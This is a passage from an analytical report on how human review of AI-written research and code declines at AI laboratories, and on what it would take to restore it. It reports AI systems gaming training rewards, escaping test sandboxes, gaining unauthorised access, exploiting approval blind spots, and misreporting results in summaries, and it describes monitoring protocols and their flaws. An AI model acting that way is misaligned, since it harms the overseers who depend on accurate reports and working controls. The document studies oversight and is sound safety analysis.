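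The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's decisions before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and engineers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. When gas did damage them on flights that returned safely, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable. They later accepted worse damage in the same way. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

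NASA's engineers studied the warnings, but they took each safe return as evidence that the design had a margin of safety. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake when a safeguard catches an agent doing something it shouldn't, because the incident shows that the safeguard worked but also that the agent would try such a thing. Vaughan's case is weaker evidence of how often organisations behave this way, since people study Challenger because it ended in disaster and hear less about organisations that tightened their rules in time.

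Even a company that wants to restore review may find it hard. Its engineers may have lost the skill or detailed knowledge they need, and rebuilding either takes time. The company may also have built its plans around the faster pace. If output has outgrown the hours its staff could spend on review, as in the elastic model, the company would have to hire many more people or produce less.

Competition makes it harder for a company to accept producing less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of criticisms from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, dropped unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety,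 including a delay to its Mythos model. Both points are fair, because a company can sometimes accept delay while refusing to promise that it always will.

The psychological evidence against a ratchet is stronger than these arguments suggest. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. If reviewers reacted to AI this way, one visible error would lead them to bring back more checking than the evidence called for.

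Lee and See's review of earlier research, *Trust in Automation* (2004), also describes trust falling after a fault and recovering gradually. A small but unpredictable fault can reduce trust more than a large, predictable one. Engineers who know that a model tends to write weak tests might therefore keep using it and check the tests, but become wary of all its work after one bizarre failure.

These findings may apply less well to AI research, because errors in it are harder to see. A forecaster soon learns the right answer, but a flawed experiment can look sound for years. Participants in a forecasting experiment can also easily go back to human judgement, which a company that relies on AI for most of its code can't do. And people who lose trust in an AI system may not review more of its work, because another form of control over it may satisfy them. Dietvorst and colleagues found in later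 work that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

### What the companies tightened after the failures of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in 2026 after problems with their models. Their responses are the best available test of whether bad results lead companies to restore human review.

Anthropic's first pause is the most relevant, because it began with flawed research work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes problems with the company's reinforcement learning environments, the tasks on which a model practises and is scored. By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Automated tools flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide on each flag, and faults were appearing faster than the company could remove them. Some environments let models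 earn rewards by cheating. In February, the company had already discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of such cheating.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, asked the environments' creators to test and repair them, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. That same spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams could not return until they met strict criteria. People examined more work, at least for a while, so the company was able to increase review when it chose to.

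Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now making warnings harder to dismiss. This is a sensible fix, but it also gives reviewers less freedom to overrule the software.

The summer pauses followed more dramatic failures. On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations by an outside partner. OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains what the company changed before restarting some of the work. Another pause followed in September, after an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

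| Pause | What stopped | Main changes | Part played by human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Common specification, new review process, repeat certification | People tested and repaired environments and ruled on flagged ones |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cybersecurity evaluations; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Classifiers that block escape attempts, stronger isolation, wider automated monitoring | Some high-risk environments must wait for manual review |
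| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run for longer | Stronger isolation, automated monitoring of many more workloads | Staff respond to the most serious alerts |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its frontier models, for 11 days | Attacks by AI agents to find weaknesses, software patches, tighter network limits, stronger monitoring | No increase reported |

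OpenAI's new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. When it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. These teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

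The new rule does tighten review, because staff have to stop the work when they are unsure, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But people read only what the software selects, and they check it only for dangerous behavior by the model. They would never see a training run that rests on a mistaken idea but shows no such behavior. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, so the human share is more likely to shrink than to grow.

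OpenAI had responded to an earlier failure in much the same way. A model working on long tasks had learned the blind spots of an approval system, and OpenAI explained that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. The company paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards around monitoring entire sessions. Incremental delegation carries a similar risk, because a company that approves each extension of an agent's freedom separately can end up with an arrangement it would have rejected at the start.

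OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment after the September pause. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on October 1. AI systems therefore helped decide when it was safe to resume training. This may have been the right choice, since people might not have found those flaws in 11 days.

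A company that relies on monitors instead of human readers needs somebody to check the monitors, and outsiders did some of that checking at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several vulnerabilities during a pilot review of the monitoring earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

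Anthropic also emphasised automation after the summer. It built classifiers that stop a model as it tries to escape, then alert a person, and it extended automated monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. It later added tests for the behaviour its earlier checks had missed. It acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still lists pull request reviews among the controls that can block an action. But according to Clinton that same month, AI does many of those reviews. In a filing for its planned share offering on October 26, Anthropic warned investors about its growing reliance on AI to write code and do research, and said that its monitoring doesn't cover every use of its models. Anthropic also said in the filing that monitoring could miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes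 UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

By late October, the companies had restored human reading in a few high-risk places and otherwise added automated monitoring. Both reacted to failure quickly and gave up a lot to do so, despite competing with each other, which doesn't fit a simple trust ratchet. The events fit a narrower version, in which failures tighten oversight as a whole but bring back little of the human review that earlier successes removed. People may end up with more control over what AI systems can do but no better understanding of the research those systems produce.

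The summer and September incidents are only a partial test because they were failures of containment, and nobody would expect a company to respond to an escaped agent by reading more of its experiments. The April freeze is a fairer test because the fault was in the work itself, and people did go back and check. An even more informative test would be a case in which AI-written research turned out to be badly wrong after people had stopped reading it.

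### Many small jumps

A user who turns on full auto-approval goes from approving each action to approving none in a single step. Anthropic's averaged curve still rises gradually because different users do this at different times and in different sessions, and because the researchers smoothed it statistically.

The curve also compares groups of users who may differ in more than experience. It includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been keener on auto-approval from the beginning, in which case experience changed people less than the curve suggests.

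A fifth of new users' sessions already ran on full auto-approval, so many people gave up checking individual actions before they could have seen a long record of good results. This is hard to reconcile with a version of the delayed account in which everyone reviews closely at first. The later rise to over 40% is compatible with trust growing over time, but it was gradual, and the settings data still showed a steady increase in June.

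The larger jumps come from organisations. When Anthropic let teams approve their own low-risk projects, a whole class of work immediately stopped needing a security specialist. A change of default can also affect most new sessions on the same day. If a laboratory's reviewers stopped checking one after another, a manager would see human review decline slowly and might have time to respond. If the laboratory moved half its codebase to automated approval, human review would fall immediately, but the manager would know the date because they had chosen it.

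A jump in the records can also come after the loss of review it appears to show. Before auto mode became the default in August, many users were probably already approving Claude Code's prompts without reading them. For those users, the change mostly saved a click and removed little actual review.

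## Checking what people understand when AI summarises AI work

A person can review everything an AI system does and still understand little of it, if they read the system's report instead of the work. Suppose an agent runs for a day and writes a page about what it did, and the responsible researcher reads the page and approves the result. Review coverage is 100%, and the review counts as substantive if the researcher also writes a comment. But the researcher's understanding still depends on what the agent left out of the page.

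### A day's work on one page

Suppose the agent spent its day testing whether a new mixture of training data improves a small language model. Its log contains 200,000 words of commands, results and notes, which would take more than 13 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Its report is 500 words and would take two minutes to read. According to the report, the new mixture raised the average score on a benchmark from 60% to 63%.

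In fact, the agent trained 12 models on each mixture. All 12 on the old mixture finished, but four on the new one became unstable and were scoring about 30% when the agent stopped them. The agent averaged only the eight that finished. With the other four included, the new mixture averages 52%, eight points worse than the old one.

The agent also changed its marking partway through the day. It marked the old models by exact match, then noticed that this rejected correct answers with a stray full stop, so it marked the new models more leniently. With lenient marking, the old models would have averaged 62%, and the gain among finished runs would have been one point instead of three. The agent had a sensible reason for the change, but recorded it only in the log and not in the report.

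The agent also assumed that the new mixture contained none of the benchmark's questions, because a note in the data folder described it as clean. If the note was wrong, the models may have seen some of the answers during training, and the last point of improvement could mean nothing. The agent never recorded this assumption, so a reader wouldn't find it in the log or in a longer summary.

Before approving anything, an experienced researcher might ask how many runs had failed. The question takes seconds to ask, but people mostly learn to ask it by running experiments and seeing some fail.

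### Full coverage, earlier loss

Summaries let people formally review much more work. In the elastic model, a team that originally spent 20% of its time on review could still review everything until output reached five times its old level. If a summary takes three minutes to read and the full work took 30, the limit rises to 50 times. At eight times the old output, review would take 16% of the team's time, less than before it used AI.

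People's understanding falls when they stop reading the work and start reading summaries, which can happen while output is still low. Some laboratory staff say they have already stopped reading code. After the switch, people still spend the same three minutes on each item as output grows, so their understanding of each one doesn't have to fall much further.

Coverage would then stay flat for a long time before it fell, as the delayed account predicts, even though comprehension had dropped much earlier. Comprehension would drop in a single step, not in the proportional decline the other account predicts. In practice, people would switch at different times and for different kinds of work, so a laboratory's average comprehension would probably decline gradually.

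A laboratory with too many summaries to read can also have another agent summarise the summaries. If each layer keeps half of the details that matter, two layers keep only a quarter, even though coverage stays at 100%.

### How accurate AI summaries are

AI summaries can also misstate results. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Most of the models described findings more broadly than the originals did, even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries written by people. A similar error in AI research would be to turn "this method helped at one model size" into "this method helps".

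Those models are now well behind the frontier, and they were summarising other people's work. There is a little evidence on newer agents that report on AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran research projects in which a lead agent gave tasks to subagents, which reported back to it. They found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misrepresented results. The lead agent, which was told to double-check the subagents' work, caught all five before they reached the final paper.

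Kirgis and colleagues don't say how many reports the subagents wrote, so the error rate is unknown. Their count of errors would also leave out any that both the lead agent and the researchers missed. The lead agent could catch misreports because it had access to the underlying work, but someone who reads only the report can't make that check.

### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Even an accurate summary may teach its reader less than doing the work would. The best evidence comes from a trial that tested learning rather than summaries. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the 52 developers an assistant based on GPT-4o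 that could write complete, correct solutions.

Everyone had up to 35 minutes to finish two short tasks with Trio as fast as they could. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and explain the library's main concepts.

InfoQ (2026) reports that developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while those without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, but the effect is fairly large either way (Cohen's d of 0.74). The gap was widest in debugging, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

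Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
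| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as developers without the assistant. The other 12 averaged 33%. This doesn't prove that asking questions protects understanding, because the groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may have asked more. But the two people who had AI write the code and then questioned it worked most like a researcher supervising an agent, and they scored highest. A researcher who questions an agent about its summary might therefore learn much more than one who only reads it.

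People may not bother to ask questions when an answer is easy to get, and a summary that arrives automatically takes almost no effort to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants could request AI help only in the middle phase. They requested it more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was gone.

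A laboratory can't see this loss in its output, because two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work yet have acquired different levels of skill, as *When the Scaffold Stays On* points out. Data on how people use AI tools also miss it, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), because they record how people use the skills they have, not whether they are forming new ones. The same paper cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale.

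### Understanding per hour

Summaries might still leave people understanding more in total, because they are quick to read. Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week, enough to read 10 items in full at 30 minutes each or 100 summaries at three minutes each. Suppose also that they can answer 80% of an examiner's questions about an item after reading it in full, and 30% after reading only a summary.

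If the team produces ten items a week, the reviewer should read them all in full. If it produces 100, full reading covers only ten and averages 8% across all 100, while summaries average 30%. If the reviewer has to use one method for everything, summaries work better once output passes about 27 items a week. Combining the two works better still, because at 27 items the reviewer has time to read seven in full and the summaries of the other 20, for an average of 43%.

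This is a good argument for summaries, especially for choosing what to read closely. But the average can mislead. If a reviewer has to answer 60% of the questions to be likely to notice a serious flaw, full reading provides proper oversight of ten items, while summaries alone provide it for none. The reviewer may also choose the wrong items to read in full, since a report that leaves out the failed runs gives no reason to look further.

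*Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) observes that how much understanding is enough depends on what it is for. Willison (2026) cites the programmer Geoffrey Litt's modest standard that people should understand code well enough to take part in the next round of work on it. A reader of summaries might meet that standard while agents make routine improvements but fall short when an experiment gives a strange result.

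A trial could test the argument for summaries directly. Researchers would plant flaws in AI work, including some that the summaries leave out, and give reviewers equal time with the agents' logs, AI summaries or both. The reviewers would then explain the work without AI. The argument would be right if reviewers with summaries found more flaws per hour and could explain more items well enough to supervise them, and if this remained true as the volume of work rose. Higher confidence or faster approval wouldn't be enough. No one seems to have published such a trial on AI research.

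### AI reviewers

The person who approves a change often sees an AI reviewer's verdict as well as a summary. A clean verdict is weaker evidence than it may seem. Clinton estimated that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site. Suppose 10% of a company's changes contain a bug as hard to find as those, and its AI reviewer catches a third of these bugs and never raises a false alarm. A change that passes review still has about a 7% chance of containing such a bug.

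*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests on GitHub that had received comments but no formal decision. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. The difference may be a poor measure of the quality of AI review, because people may have chosen to review the more promising changes.

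Chowdhury and colleagues also found many unhelpful comments. In 60% of the AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. They didn't make the same calculation for merged pull requests, so they can't show that unhelpful comments led projects to abandon the changes.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared human and AI reviewers across 278,790 conversations about specific blocks of code in 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI agents. The data end in November 2025, and newer agents may do better.

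More than 95% of the agents' comments suggested improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers also asked what the code was meant to do and passed on knowledge about it. Conversations started by an agent ended after the first comment 85–87% of the time.

The missing conversations matter more for people's understanding than the rejected suggestions do. An AI reviewer could catch every bug in a change without any person learning why the change exists. Zhong and colleagues also found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments when reviewing agent-written code than human-written code. If that means agent-written code takes more discussion to understand, having another agent review it removes the discussion where people most need it.

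### What informed reviewers noticed

The main experiment by Kirgis and colleagues shows how much a reviewer may need to know. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The agents completed all the engineering and wrote papers. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version and rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

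One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the agent had tried a few ways to use a model's internal signals, failed, and concluded that no such signal could help. The agent had designed six statistics by hand. Someone who read only the conclusion wouldn't know how few it had tried, and a newcomer to the subject might not know what else it could have tried. The other reviewer, David Africa, called the writing "dense and heavily hedged", which can leave a reader unsure what the agent did even when it reports its doubts honestly.

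The agents could also use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It rejected every draft and raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but mixed them with many minor ones. The agents gave all the objections similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats. Another AI tool recommended acceptance all four times an agent used it. The human experts' advantage seems to have come mainly from knowing which faults were fatal, and less from finding more faults.

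Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, but they still plan to test newer models. The reviewers also judged whether the work deserved publication, which is a stricter standard than whether a laboratory could use it.

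Both reviewers had spent months on the question they were judging. A laboratory that has only recently automated its research employs many people with such experience, who can fill in much of what a summary leaves out. If they spend the next few years reading summaries, their experience will go out of date, and new colleagues may never gain it. Summaries could therefore work well at first but leave readers understanding less each year, even if nobody became complacent or ran out of time.

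### Verified but not understood

People can confirm that some results are correct without an expert reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and presented them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

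Someone who knows that Lean has accepted a proof has strong reason to believe the theorem, even without understanding why it is true. Pesce (2026) argues in *Limits of Truth* that this kind of checking works no matter how capable the AI system that wrote the proof is, but that people eventually lose the ability to judge the work themselves.

People still have to understand what the software has checked. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every whole number above 10, but the formal statement covers only numbers that are both above 10 and below 5. Lean will accept a proof because no such numbers exist, so the statement has no exceptions. The proof is valid, but the mathematician has learned nothing about the numbers they cared about.

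AI research rarely has an equivalent of Lean. Software can confirm that an agent's code produces the reported score, but rarely that the experiment was sound. In the data-mixture example, rerunning the code would give 63% again, because it would drop the same failed runs and use the same lenient marking. One of the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study wrote a script to reproduce every result in its paper, but the reviewer still rejected the paper.

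Verification may be enough for people who only want to use a result. An engineer can rely on a faster sorting program without knowing why it is faster, if somebody has proved that it always sorts correctly. People who have to decide what to research next, or explain why a model has started to misbehave, need to understand more than whether a result is correct.

### Unaided checks

A laboratory has to test what people understand, because neither coverage nor verification shows it. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what such a test should measure. They define the Cognitive Integrity Threshold as the least understanding a person needs to oversee AI work in a given role. A person above the threshold can check whether an output is right and not just plausible, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. All three are necessary,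 and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another.

People have to take the test without AI help, because someone who explains a piece of work with a summary at hand may just be repeating the summary. For software engineers, Lin and colleagues suggest several exercises:

- talk through the conditions that a program relies on
- diagnose a planted bug
- give the reasons for an extension before writing it
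- trace the causes of a past incident

The researcher in the data-mixture example could do a similar exercise by explaining, without looking at the report, why the new mixture scored higher and what evidence would change their mind.

Lin and colleagues argue that oversight often collapses suddenly at the threshold. While everything runs normally, AI help makes up for what people no longer understand. When something unusual happens, they can't work out which assumption failed. Their understanding may still have declined gradually before the collapse.

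The argument is plausible, but Lin and colleagues have no data of their own and don't say where the threshold lies for any job. Regular unaided checks could show whether understanding really drops suddenly. A decline in scores for months before a team mishandles an incident would mean that the incident exposed a gradual loss, whereas scores that stayed high until shortly before it would mean the loss was sudden.

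Lin and colleagues also warn that people will treat such checks as box-ticking if their company rewards only speed. They suggest that companies count time spent on verification and reconstruction as good performance.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits that make unaided checks a condition for continuing the work. Auditors, preferably from outside the company, first spend time learning its systems. They then follow its research and choose contributions to examine, some at random and some because of warning signs, such as output that rises while review comments fall. They prepare without telling the team, then question its members for perhaps 90 minutes.

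The team must show that it thoroughly understands the design, implementation and process, but it needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Different team members may answer different questions, but they have to know the answers themselves. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* similarly treats a stored answer as a resource, not as understanding.

The team can pass, pass on condition that it fills a gap, or fail. After a failure, the company has to pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. The team can appeal, but the pause continues during the appeal. After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

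Bodkin and colleagues give a fictional example of a team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. The team leader explains the design well and tells the auditors that the software excludes runs that end early. When the auditors ask to see where it does this, a colleague discovers that the software instead fills in an unfinished run's missing scores with the median from the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, even though somebody reviewed every pull request.

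In a second fictional case, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and reported only the second run. The engineer can explain what happened and name the possible causes, but admits they can't justify leaving out the first run. The team still passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because audits measure understanding rather than research quality. A laboratory could therefore pass all its audits and still do poor research.

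Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, which would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure if 10% of all contributions would fail an audit. The pilot would occupy two full-time auditors for about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours. Laboratory staff would spend about 150 hours, or seven hours per audit. These figures exclude the staff time needed to train auditors and give them access, but the total still seems small for a company with thousands of employees.

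Finding suitable auditors may be harder than paying for them. They need as much expertise as the researchers they question, and few people outside the companies have it. An auditor who depends on the company for income or access may also be reluctant to fail a team. Short notice and follow-up questions make cramming harder but don't rule it out. The grading standards are untested, so the pilot would have two auditors grade each team separately and aim for at least 90% agreement.

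Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the audit was too easy. Auditing a few people on work they had never seen could help check this. They should fail, and if they passed, the audit would be too easy to be of much use.

Audits would also be slow to show when understanding falls. Auditors would need about 49 audits before a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 25%, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level. At the pilot's rate of two a week, each set would take almost six months. Recording the share of questions that people answered well would give a finer measure than pass or fail. Auditors could also score answers about recent and older work separately.

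## Applying the tests to the AI laboratories

The AI laboratories publish much less about human review than about output. Their figures show roughly when work sped up, and a few of their staff have said when they stopped reading it. Neither is as good as the company records that He and colleagues used, but together they allow a rough version of the same tests.

### The laboratories' own figures

The table combines figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's September post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). All the figures are self-reported.

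| Period | Laboratory | Self-reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | Anthropic | Code merged per engineer stays level |
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude writes a low single-digit percentage of merged code |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Code per engineer starts to climb, as Claude begins to run code and not just suggest it |
| Start of 2026 | OpenAI | The median researcher makes only modest use of coding agents |
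| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude "leads" under 1% of AI R&D |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | The median of 130 research staff estimates producing 4 times as much as without AI |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | The typical engineer merges 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Claude writes over 80% of merged code |
| Before June 2026 | OpenAI | Agents run for fewer hours in total than researchers work |
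| Six months before the September report | OpenAI | Over half of successful tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours need at least one human intervention |
| Mid-August 2026 | OpenAI | Agents run for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D |

Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. Lines are still a useful measure of how much there is to read. For each unit of code an engineer merged in 2024, an engineer now merges eight. Claude wrote at least 6.4 of those units, so nobody gained the understanding that comes from writing that code.

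The fourfold estimate is less reliable. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, among other problems. Even a correct estimate would not measure the speed of research. Redwood Research guesses, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, that staff would have to work about five times faster for overall AI progress to double.

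The share of research that Claude "leads" comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude then researched how much of each task AI does, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

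People's role may have changed less suddenly than the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months suggests, because a task counts as led by Claude once it crosses a threshold on the scale. If many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a small improvement in Claude would move them all across it while changing people's part in each only slightly. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or above in August, so at least 64% was at "collaborates", where AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. People who direct work that closely probably still understand a good deal of it.

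EconoTimes' *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still used the August figure on October 17. Two data points, February and August, are too few to show the shape of a curve.

### What staff say about reading the work

Bodkin and colleagues quote two OpenAI researchers who describe people giving up reading code. Daniel Selsam wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. Selsam now barely looks at raw code. The other researcher, who posts on X as roon, said that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to read what another has produced. roon described this as recent and thought people were still reading the code "even 1-1.5 generations ago".

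A generation could mean a few months or more than a year, depending on which releases count. Still, roon's recollection fits the timing that the delayed account predicts, because people kept reading while models were already writing a lot of code. But the reason roon gives, that staff had no choice, differs from the one in that account. It suggests that there was too much to read, not that staff had come to trust the model. Selsam mentions both the ability and the will to read, and people can lose the will because the model is reliable, reading is dull or nobody rewards it.

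The Anthropic employees quoted in *When AI builds itself* say less about reading. One started relying heavily on Claude around May 2025 and stopped writing code around December, about seven months later, but may still read all the code. Another said that on good days everything is automated and their own work seems not to matter, while on other days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

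The second employee's experience resembles falling below the threshold that Lin and colleagues proposed, where people can't cope with anything unusual. If people don't notice they have lost track until something breaks, they will date the loss to that moment, even if their understanding had been declining for months. Their testimony about timing will therefore tend to favour the delayed account.

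A third Anthropic employee regretted the loss of small favours between colleagues, such as helping to get a script running, which used to create "a little mutual awareness". OpenAI has measured something similar. Fewer researchers now attend the office hours where its teams help troubleshoot experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of its main technical support channels have also declined. OpenAI presents this as the removal of a bottleneck, probably rightly, but people also learned about each other's work this way, and review records would not show that loss.

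All of these people chose to speak, or agreed to let their employer quote them. Selsam was writing about risk, and Anthropic chose quotations from internal discussions to use in a report about automation. A researcher who still reads every line of code has little reason to say so. The testimony shows that some OpenAI researchers have largely stopped reading code, but it can't show how many, or when a typical researcher stopped.

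### Was review holding work up?

The answer on this test is fairly clear for Anthropic. By mid-2026 it was reporting that human code review had become a new bottleneck as it pushed more code around the organisation. Review can be a bottleneck only if changes still have to wait for a person, so Anthropic's engineers can't simply have stopped reviewing because they trusted Claude. In Clinton's August account, events happened in the same order as at He and colleagues' company: output rose, reviewers fell behind, and the company then relaxed its rules.

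*The End of Code Review* put review at 10–15% of developers' working hours. If that was true of Anthropic's engineers in 2024, reading eight times as many lines at the same pace would take 80–120% of their time, not counting the time they spent directing agents. Unless Claude's code is much quicker to check than a colleague's, by then they must have been reading each line less carefully or skipping some lines.

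By the same arithmetic, keeping attention per line constant would take 20–30% of working hours at twice the old output and 40–60% at four times. Engineers who no longer wrote much code could have found the time at twice the output, and perhaps at four times. Attention per line had therefore almost certainly fallen by the second quarter of 2026, but it could have started to fall in early 2025 or held steady for most of that year. Anthropic's figures fit either the fixed-capacity or the elastic model.

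OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort, and computing power to become a tighter limit, but it doesn't name review as a bottleneck. Its agents ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday in August, so a researcher who watched them full-time could have followed less than a third of their running time live. The agents may have spent much of that time waiting for programs to finish. The pace of the change is more informative than the ratio, because until June the agents ran for less time than people worked.

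OpenAI's report also gives some evidence of what happens when checks slow down one kind of work. On August 7, the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the fall. Although these were security restrictions rather than review requirements, researchers facing a long review queue might also move to work with fewer checks, which would shorten the queue without anyone reading more.

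### When automated review arrived

An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase before they merge, but *When AI builds itself* does not say when this began. Code per engineer began to climb in 2025 and rose more steeply in 2026, so Anthropic may have introduced the reviewer between the two increases, but this is a guess.

The company has given two reasons for changing how it reviews code. The first is trust in Claude's code. *When AI builds itself* introduces the automated reviewer just after reporting that many staff think this code is now as good as people's. The second, given by Clinton, is that people couldn't review code fast enough. Both could be true, as they may have been at He and colleagues' company.

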